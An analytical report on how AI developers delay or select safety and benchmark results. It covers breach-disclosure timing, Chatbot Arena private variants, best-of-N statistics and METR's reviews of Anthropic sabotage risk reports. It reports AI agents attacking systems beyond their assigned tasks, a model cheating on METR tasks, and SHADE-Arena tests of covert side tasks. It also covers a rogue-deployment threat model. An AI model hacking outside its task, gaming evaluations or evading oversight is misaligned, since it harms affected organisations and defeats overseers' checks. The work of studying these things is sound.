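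Google confirmed in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, that a Gemini model had breached three companies during a test in May. The confirmation came three to five months after the test. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) mentions the report but doesn't say when Google discovered the breaches, so Google could have learned of them as early as May or only when reporters called.

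The two disclosures still differ, because Anthropic published its own account, whereas Google confirmed the breaches only after the newspaper reported them. An analyst measuring how long developers take to disclose such incidents voluntarily should treat Google's case as censored on the day of the newspaper report, since Google had not disclosed the breaches by then and nobody can know when it would have done so without the report. However, censoring the case there breaks the usual assumption that the end of observation is unrelated to the chances of publication, because reporters may be more likely to uncover the incidents that companies most want to keep quiet.

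In one other case, the discovery date is public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and the company concluded about a week later, on July 20, that they had probably been responsible, according to its technical report. OpenAI published that detailed report on August 26, 37 days after reaching the conclusion. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16, so OpenAI had less opportunity to stay silent than a developer whose victims hadn't noticed anything.

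OpenAI took longer to disclose some other incidents. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation in June, and that the public learned of this only in late September. An analyst should check whether these incidents happened during evaluations before adding them to the list.

For the Anthropic and Google breaches, she could ask the affected organisations when the developer first contacted them. The developer must have known about the breach by that day, and the organisations' records don't depend on whether it later told the public. She could also ask the developer what happened between that day and the disclosure. The developer may have spent some of that time helping the organisations fix the weaknesses, which is a good reason to delay disclosure.

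### Delay by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can publish late too. UK AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of Astra on September 28, which was 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

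This result is unfavourable to the case for release, and customers could use Astra for more than three weeks before they could read it. The length of the delay doesn't show who was responsible. The institute may have needed the time for analysis and writing, or OpenAI may have needed it to check the text for confidential information. An interviewer could find out how long each took by asking when the institute finished the tests, when it sent OpenAI a draft and when OpenAI replied. The delays in the AIDS trials discussed earlier can similarly be divided into the researchers' time and the journals' time.

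If OpenAI knew the result before September 3, the company could have summarised it in the system card. But the card included other criticism from the institute, so OpenAI can't have postponed all of the institute's unwelcome findings.

### Long delays and time-lag bias

Time-lag bias is a difference in delay between unfavourable and favourable results, so a long average delay doesn't establish it. Suppose two developers each have 30 good safety results and 10 bad ones. The first publishes all 40 results 60 days after launch. The second publishes the good results at launch and the bad ones 30 days later, so its average delay is only 7.5 days. The first developer is much slower, but its readers know at launch that they have no results. The second developer's readers see only the 30 good results at launch and may conclude that the model has no problems.

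A table of system card dates can't show this difference, because every result in a card appears on the same day. It could still show whether cards with worse results come out later. For example, a developer might have released eight models, four of them with unfavourable results under a rule the analyst fixed in advance. If delay were unrelated to the results, the chance that those four would have the four longest delays is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. But if the developer published every card on launch day, all eight delays would be zero and couldn't be ranked.

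For some 2026 releases, developers published bad news promptly. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold in some areas before safeguards were applied. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced equally promptly that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. These examples count against the idea that developers always delay bad news, but they don't rule out delays for results left out of those documents.

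An analyst can look for finer differences by dating each result separately. On September 30, Google announced a record 77.9% for Argon on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks. In the October safety report, according to thezvi, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching several of Google's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and evading human oversight. The favourable capability score came out before the unfavourable safety findings. But Google had limited access to the model from the start because of its hacking ability, so part of the bad news was already public. A 217-page safety report also takes longer to prepare than a benchmark score, whatever its findings.

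It is fairer to compare favourable and unfavourable results of the same kind, such as safety evaluations of the same model. With enough results, the analyst can use the Cox model to compare their publication delays, adjusting for results that share a card, since they also share a publication decision.

Corrections need their own dates, since a wrong score can mislead readers until the developer replaces it. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after launch. xAI corrected Grok 4.6's results on four tests, including one on self-harm, after five days. The changelog lists the tests but omits the old scores. An analyst who had saved the first version of the card could check whether the errors had made the model look better or worse. If a developer's errors usually make its models look better, readers get the unfavourable results late even though every card came out on time.

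## Testing whether a published score was selected

If a developer runs a test ten times and publishes the best result on launch day, the score is real and published promptly, but it is probably too high. Readers can't tell from the score that there were nine other runs. The clearest evidence on this kind of selection comes from a public leaderboard where outsiders counted the hidden runs.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

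Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where a user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Developers can also test unreleased models there under an alias. The public sees the score of an unreleased model only if the developer releases it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted these variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena appeared to have removed private tests from the data it shared, so the team collected its own. From January to March 2025, the team's script took part in 5,864 battles between pairs of models, about 150 a day. It asked both models who they were, usually adding a simple question such as the capital of England, and then voted for a tie. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the rankings. The script recorded each model's alias and answer. For example, "kronus"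 answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta.

Singh and colleagues used this method to attribute 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 to Meta on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April, shortly after these tests. Another 14 aliases remained unidentified.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Anyone can download Llama and build on it, so another company's model may also identify itself as Llama. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them. Seven of Meta's 27 variants ("unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7") gave between one and four identifying answers each, whereas "kronus" gave 73. Excluding those seven would still leave Meta with 20 variants. In its reply, Arena disputed several of the paper's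 claims, but not the count of Meta's variants.

The result is an independent list of private variants without their scores, so an analyst can count how many chances Meta had to choose a good score but can't tell how good the rejected ones were.

### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues ran a trial with models from Cohere, where several of them work, to measure what a developer could gain from private testing. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B under different aliases, without telling Arena that the models were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

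Arena calculates scores from votes with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that users prefer model A to model B depends on the difference between their scores, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 17-point lead means that users would prefer the higher-scoring copy about 52.4% of the time. The true figure for identical copies is 50%.

Chance can easily explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 21 points on either side of each score, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the difference. Two identical models would therefore score at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, and it was right that the trial showed nothing beyond ordinary statistical noise. However, a developer that sees both scores and publishes only the higher one benefits from that noise every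 time.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Two identical models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so users probably preferred one version to the other.

### How much a developer gains by publishing the best result

Suppose a developer tests N identical variants, and each score equals the true value μ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. With two variants, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The gap between two independent normal draws averages 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the higher score exceeds the true value by about 0.56σ on average.

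For any N, the expected best score is

E[best] = μ + σ ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral runs over all values of x. For the best score to lie at x, one of the N draws must land there and the other N − 1 must fall below it, which explains the term N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1). The integral is about 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.0 for N = 27.

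The table applies this to scores with a standard error of 10 points, close to the one in Cohere's trial. The fourth column is for variants that also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Variants tested | Gain in standard deviations | Gain if variants are identical | Gain if variants differ | Part of the latter gain due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 13 points | 3 points |
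| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 34 points | 7 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 45 points | 9 points |

Real differences between variants increase the gain because they spread the scores out more. The two variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4 points. Noise contributes only a fifth of that variance (100 out of 500), and so only a fifth of the gain. If the developer picked the best of 27 different variants and somebody retested the winner, it would lose about 9 points of its 45-point gain on average.

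The arithmetic is the same for safety tests, except that the developer would publish the lowest failure rate rather than the highest score. On a benchmark with fixed questions, σ measures how much scores vary between repeated runs. This variation is often smaller than the published margin of error, which may also account for the choice of questions.

A reader who knows the number of runs (N) and the standard error of each score (σ) can correct for selection among identical runs. For example, she would subtract about 15 points from the best of ten scores if each had a standard error of 10 points. She can't do this without knowing N.

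### Arena's reply

Arena calculated that a developer would gain only about 11 points by testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 18 points for 50 identical variants. It multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants, and this approximation is too high when N is this small. The exact calculation gives about 14 points, so Arena and the paper roughly agree about identical variants.

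They disagree much more about variants that differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that appears to come from Arena, attributes to Singh and colleagues a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, and objects that they merely drew numbers from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. In a later version of their paper, Singh and colleagues simulate individual votes, fit the Bradley-Terry model to them, and report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. A summary box in the same version gives about 100 points from 10 variants. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because testing fewer variants can't produce a larger gain. The lower figure is more credible, since both the main text and the appendix give it.

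Even the 50-point gain depends on an assumption about how much variants differ. With 20 variants, it implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among their scores. The paper's only direct evidence of this spread is one pair of Aya Vision 32B models, which is too little to establish what is typical.

Arena also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is a reasonable defence if the developer releases the winning variant, because the score then measures, apart from noise, how much Arena's users like the released model. But the comparison between developers is still unfair if one tested 27 variants and another tested one, because the second may have had an equally good variant that it never tested.

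The defence fails if the public gets a different model from the one tested. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to please human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and that Arena would add the downloadable version (quoted in Willison, 2025). The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. It doesn't name the provider, but the number of variants matches Meta's.

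Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cohere competes with the companies that Singh and colleagues criticise, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models. They disclose this in the paper. Arena says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models from January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues list six by March, when their count stops, and say that the four on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, according to its *FAQ*. Neither side's interest affects the calculation of best-of-N gains, which anyone can repeat.

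Singh and colleagues also disagree with Arena about who could use private testing. They describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no private variants from academic laboratories. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants as long as there was capacity. But it confirmed that it publishes results only for models available to the public, which makes the selection possible.

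### What Arena has changed

In its reply, Arena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label on September 18, 2025, for any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. This rule is broader than the one Arena promised, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes rather than a specific number.

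Fresh votes remove more of the bias if Arena discards the old ones. Suppose that the first 3,000 votes overstate a model's score by 14 points. After another 3,000 votes, the overstatement falls to about 7 points if Arena pools all the votes, and to zero on average if it discards the first 3,000. Arena doesn't specify in its policy which it does. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1, without giving a reason in its changelog. An analyst who had saved the earlier scores could check how far they moved, although the model itself might also have changed.

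Arena (2026) adds two further rules to the policy in LMArena (2025), which used the organisation's former name. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score. A developer that wants an early public listing for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. This second rule should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion.

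Under both rules, a developer can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues recommended a published limit on the number of variants tested at once, such as three, and a ban on retracting scores. Arena has adopted neither recommendation, so leaderboard readers still don't know how many variants a developer tried.

### Choosing the settings

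A developer can also get a favourable score by choosing the test settings. This is harder to detect by rerunning the test, because each setting may give a similar score every time.

ARC Prize made the choice of score visible by publishing both of GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. On its own, the 99.9% on OpenAI's launch page would suggest that the benchmark was essentially solved, while the 62.7% from the standard harness would suggest that Astra was still far behind people, who can solve all of the benchmark's environments. ARC Prize recommends the standard harness for comparisons with other models.

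METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on an even less visible choice, which is how to count attempts in which the model cheated. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It published three estimates for Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because METR counted the cheating attempts differently for each, and the estimate is higher when those attempts count as successes than when they count as failures.

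A reader who saw only the lowest estimate would think that Sol could manage about a day and a half of skilled work, while one who saw only the highest would think it could manage nearly seven 40-hour weeks. Neither reader would learn that the model cheated often enough to change the estimate by a factor of more than 20, which is itself an unfavourable safety result. METR published all three estimates and does not consider them robust. The two higher estimates are particularly doubtful because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

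If a developer had quoted only one of METR's three estimates, an analyst would need to know whether the developer had chosen the counting rule before seeing the results. She could also check whether it had applied the same rule to earlier models. A developer could defend any of the three rules, so a good argument for the one it used is weak evidence that it didn't select the result.

### What an independent rerun can detect

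An outsider with access to the model can repeat a published test. If the developer published the best of many noisy runs, the new score will usually be lower. One lower score proves little, because about half of scores published without selection would also fall on a second run. A pattern of lower scores across many tests is more convincing.

Suppose the analyst repeats 20 benchmarks under the published conditions. If the developer had not selected its runs, each new score would be equally likely to be higher or lower than the published one, ignoring ties, and the chance that at least 15 of the 20 would be lower is about 2%. The size of the shortfall can also suggest how many runs the developer chose from. If it published the best of ten runs each time, the published scores would exceed the new ones by roughly 1.5 standard errors of a single run, on average.

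Before she accuses anyone, the analyst has to rule out other explanations for a lower score:

- The developer may have changed the model since the first test, even if the name is the same.
- The harness or its settings may differ in ways that the developer did not describe.
- The public version may have stronger safeguards. Astra's public version refuses advanced security tasks, so an ordinary customer couldn't reproduce its perfect score on ExploitBench.

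She may also be unable to afford many repetitions. One run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness costs about $26,000, so ten runs would cost around $260,000.

A rerun can also confirm a score inflated by test contamination, since the model will do well on familiar questions again. Singh and colleagues tested a milder form of this problem by training models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from Arena requests, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Rerunning ArenaHard would have confirmed the improvement, and only the MMLU results showed how narrow it was. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't establish that the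 same training would raise a score on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to applying the size of the effect to Arena, but training on requests like those in a test could still raise the score without making the model more useful elsewhere.

Reruns help least when the developer has left out a whole test. An outsider can run the missing test and may get an alarming result, but that result doesn't show whether the developer ran the test too. The analyst has to return to the evaluation matrix to find that out.

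### Funnel plots and selection models

When many published studies estimate the same effect, their results can contain signs of selection even without a list of the unpublished ones. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Large studies have small standard errors and should lie close to the true effect, while small studies should scatter widely on both sides, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If small studies with unexciting results stay unpublished, part of one side of the funnel will be missing. Vandenbroucke looked for such a gap in the research on passive smoking.

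A lopsided funnel can have other causes. For example, small studies may find a larger effect because the people in them had heavier exposure. The analyst also can't determine from the plot how much to correct the average.

A selection model attempts the correction by describing how studies come to be published. Copas and Shi (2000), in *Reanalysis of epidemiological evidence on lung cancer and passive smoking*, applied one to 37 published studies of lung cancer among non-smokers who lived with smokers. Taken at face value, the studies indicated an excess risk of 24%. In a simplified form that ignores real differences in risk between studies, the model has two equations:

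y = μ + sε

z = a + b/s + δ

Here y is a study's estimate, μ is the true effect, s is the standard error and ε is the random error. Researchers publish the study if z is above zero. When b is positive, larger studies are more likely to be published because they have a smaller s. The random terms ε and δ each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is positive, a study that overestimates the effect by chance is more likely to be published than one that underestimates it.

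Among published studies with standard error s, the average estimate is then

μ + ρ s λ(a + b/s), where λ(u) = φ(u)/Φ(u).

The function λ is large when publication is unlikely, so the bias is worst for small studies with a low chance of publication. These studies measure risk on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the true excess risk is 15% and ρ is 0.5. The average published excess risk would be about 35% for small studies with a standard error of 0.4 and a 50% chance of publication, and about 16% for large studies with a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% chance.

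Nobody can tell from the published studies how many others exist, so Copas and Shi tried different assumptions. If the 37 studies came from 60, the excess risk would fall from 24% to about 15%. Passive smoking would still look harmful, but much of the apparent effect would be due to selection.

An independent list of studies can help decide which assumption is plausible. A total of 60 means that 38% of the studies were unpublished. Misakian and Bero found that 23% of their 61 studies were unpublished, which would imply a total of about 48 lung cancer studies and a smaller correction. If all the studies that their interviews probably missed were also unpublished, the share would be 45% and the total about 67. The comparison is rough because their studies weren't limited to lung cancer, but it gives some basis for a number that Copas and Shi could only assume.

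AI evaluations seldom provide enough suitable data for either tool. A funnel plot needs studies that estimate the same effect, as the passive smoking studies did for the extra risk of lung cancer from living with a smoker. The 34 evaluations in OpenAI's July tables for GPT-5.6 Sol each measure a different ability, so their scores have no common true value to form a funnel around. Statisticians often advise against testing a funnel for asymmetry with fewer than about ten studies, and a test with even ten can easily miss a real bias. Developers also often publish scores without the standard errors an analyst needs to draw the plot.

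Funnel plots would work best on a set of uplift studies that measure the same kind of help on similar tasks, or on many groups' results for one model on one benchmark. The groups would have to use similar harnesses, because otherwise a lopsided funnel might reflect the software they chose rather than the results they withheld.

### Treating silence as bad news

When there are too few results for statistical analysis, a reader may still be inclined to assume that a missing result is bad. Two economists, Grossman (1981) in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*, formalized this argument. They showed that under certain conditions sellers disclose everything, because buyers assume the worst about those who stay silent.

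Suppose that models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that every developer knows its own score. If nobody published, readers would assume an average of 50, so any developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. Readers would then assume that the remaining developers averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

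The argument assumes that publishing is free, that readers can trust a published score to be genuine, and that everyone agrees on which scores are good. The last assumption fails for dangerous capabilities, since a missing hacking score could mean that the model is alarmingly good at hacking or embarrassingly bad at it. The argument also assumes that readers know the developer has a score to disclose and draw the right conclusion when the developer withholds it.

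AI readers often don't know whether a score exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that a seller can then withhold bad news and pass for one that has no information. In the example, let p be the probability that a developer ran the test. It will withhold any score below a threshold

t = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p,

which is also the average score that a well-informed reader should expect from a silent developer. If p is 80%, the threshold is about 31. Among the silent developers, about 55% are hiding a low score and the rest never ran the test. If p is 50%, the threshold rises to about 41, so developers can hide more results and silence is less damaging.

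How much a reader should infer from a missing safety score depends on the evaluation's grade in the analyst's list. If the evaluation is confirmed, p is 1 and the threshold falls to zero, so the reader should be very suspicious, provided that the other assumptions hold. If it is only expected, p may be much lower, and the reader should lower her opinion of the model by less. A good reason for secrecy, such as a hazardous method, also weakens the inference, because the developer might then withhold even a good score.

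Experiments suggest that people aren't suspicious enough when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of volunteers played a simple game. One player learned a number and could either reveal it or say nothing. The other then guessed the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was higher. Disclosure was free, lying was impossible and both players knew that the number existed, so the theory predicted almost complete disclosure. Instead, players revealed high numbers and withheld lower ones. When a player said nothing, the guesser tended to guess too high, which benefited the silent player.

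*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found similar evidence outside the laboratory, in American films that studios had not shown to critics before release. These films tended to be worse than average, but withholding them from critics was associated with 10% to 30% higher box-office revenue, after adjustment for other differences. Some filmgoers apparently did not take the missing reviews as a warning.

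In Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment, guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been. AI customers rarely get such feedback, because a developer that withholds a result seldom publishes it later.

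## What outside reviewers of unredacted reports can confirm

A reader who can't see a withheld passage may be able to rely on someone who has seen it. Anthropic has several times let METR read non-public material behind a risk report, a document arguing that a model's dangers are acceptably low. For two of these reports, METR compared the full and public versions and stated publicly whether the redactions mattered.

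At Anthropic's request, METR first judged redactions by four criteria. Three were how much the company had removed, whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons, and whether the redactions fairly balanced commercial interests and transparency. The fourth, materiality, was whether any removed passage bore on METR's disagreements with the report, and it is the most useful for detecting selective reporting.

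Searching for unpublished studies can reveal omissions that a review of an unredacted report would miss, but it gives less access to the findings. Misakian and Bero established that 14 unpublished studies existed, but had to rely on investigators for the results. METR could read exactly what Anthropic had removed from its report, although Anthropic had chosen what went into that report in the first place. Suppose a developer runs 40 evaluations, discusses 30 in its full report and removes three of those from the public version. A reviewer can confirm what the full report said about those three, but no redaction mark shows that the other ten are missing, because they are in neither version.

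### The pilot report on sabotage

In its October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also question employees and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

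The redactions were fairly small, and the public version marked each one. They covered details of training, the filtering of training data, differences between model generations, and the state of internal research. Anthropic (2025) said that these passages could help people misuse models or would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. Anthropic's technical staff could read all the redacted passages, so METR was not the only party able to notice a misleading redaction.

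METR agreed with the redactions but considered two of them material. One concerned how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and the other an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had given METR this information. Readers know that the missing details matter and that METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but they can't check the computing estimate, which METR couldn't directly verify either.

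METR found a more serious problem by questioning Anthropic than by reading the redacted material. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide bad intentions rather than abandon them. Anthropic first replied that any training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

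The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have endorsed a false assumption. To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed that the risk was low. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had improved the report. The report largely accepts METR's review but does not endorse every concern.

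### Two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic gave METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and a revised one on March 3. METR therefore published two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. It recommends the first because that version covers the report as originally received.

Publishing both reviews makes Anthropic's revisions visible. In February, for example, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a source of dangerous goals, when other stages of training could also produce them. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped the objection. It also changed its verdict on that part of the argument from "mostly agree" to "agree". The second review omits two significant and six minor criticisms from the first. Anyone who read only the second would think Anthropic's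 original argument had been stronger than it was.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of the report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted information did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

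This verdict covers only the five passages. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published the answers. METR does reveal some of them:

- Anthropic had tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. The company reported that it had failed to draw out the model's full ability but gave no score. It told METR that the score was low.
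- Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower.
- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check found them no more worrying than the rest.

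An analyst could use the first answer to fill a cell in her matrix that would otherwise read "mentioned, no result". The first two answers also support the case for release, since they suggest that the model is worse at subversion than readers might have feared. They give no sign that Anthropic was hiding danger. But METR did not set out to list everything the company had told it, so the analyst can't tell from these answers whether the unpublished results were favourable overall.

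METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 argued, in a section on automated research and development, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The section relied on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in the section, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

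The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially chose an answer other than "unlikely": three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

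METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objects that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative, when the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR published a second review that assumed Anthropic would correct the mistake, and again recommended the original review to readers.

The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. If it had questioned the other 11 too, some of them might have changed their answers in the opposite direction. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, but the summary in the Risk Report made the survey look more reassuring than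 it was.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies another weakness in the wording. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result even if all 16 employees had put the probability at 45%, which is not low.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A developer that quoted only METR's agreement would be reporting the review selectively.

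### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports each began with a document Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote the risk assessment itself, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

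Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. Each company also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR assessed the companies rather than particular releases, so it could consider models that might never have a system card.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on that basis. In its redaction statement, METR says that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participant.

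The assurance is limited. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls this judgement subjective. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text does not mention these removals. Some of those claims were unwelcome to the companies, so the published evidence for them may be weaker than the evidence METR saw. A company could also have removed an embarrassing test result on another subject, such as biology, without affecting the assurance.

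Any company could also leave METR's exercise silently before approving the use of its information, much as developers can withdraw private variants from Chatbot Arena. A fifth company could have taken part, disliked the findings and left. Readers can't estimate how likely that is from the four that stayed.

### The developer's control over the review

The companies' influence over publication differed from one exercise to another.

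| Exercise | Developer's power over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Review for sensitive information, and a general veto | METR reworded one minor criticism |
| Automated R&D section | Review for sensitive information, and a general veto | No redactions |
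| Frontier Risk Report | No right to approve the report, but power to redact private information or leave silently | Companies removed some details, and METR made minor edits after their comments |

A veto can distort the record even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid it. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was working on the Opus 4.6 and automated R&D reviews. If Anthropic had blocked either review, outsiders could have noticed that it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redacting sensitive information.

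METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report, including the silent exit, and made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, which an analyst studying selective reporting would want. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

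METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free usage. A company that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate with the next one, leaving METR with no unredacted report to read. Mandatory audits could reduce this dependence.

Despite these constraints, METR found an incorrect answer about training and a miscounted survey. Both errors made a model look safer than the company could show it was, and an outsider could hardly have found either by comparing published documents.

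### Anthropic's August report and the pledges to embed evaluators

Anthropic published a Risk Report on August 14, 2026. It covers two models that Anthropic did not expect to release widely, one of them somewhat more capable than its released model Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the report but had not. Anthropic had instead included a review by Claude, its own model. Claude also assessed an incident that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude's review is no substitute for an outside one, because Anthropic trains Claude and chooses what it reads.

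Part of the report later received outside review. METR's *Updates* lists a review of the section on misalignment, dated October 20, 67 days after the report, and one of the section on automated R&D, dated November 5, 83 days after. It lists no review of the report's third main subject, biological and chemical weapons. METR said of an earlier report that it lacked the expertise to assess risks in that field, so a different reviewer would probably have to assess them.

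In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator working inside a company could see evidence that never reaches a risk report. But in early October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to the Reuters investigation discussed earlier.

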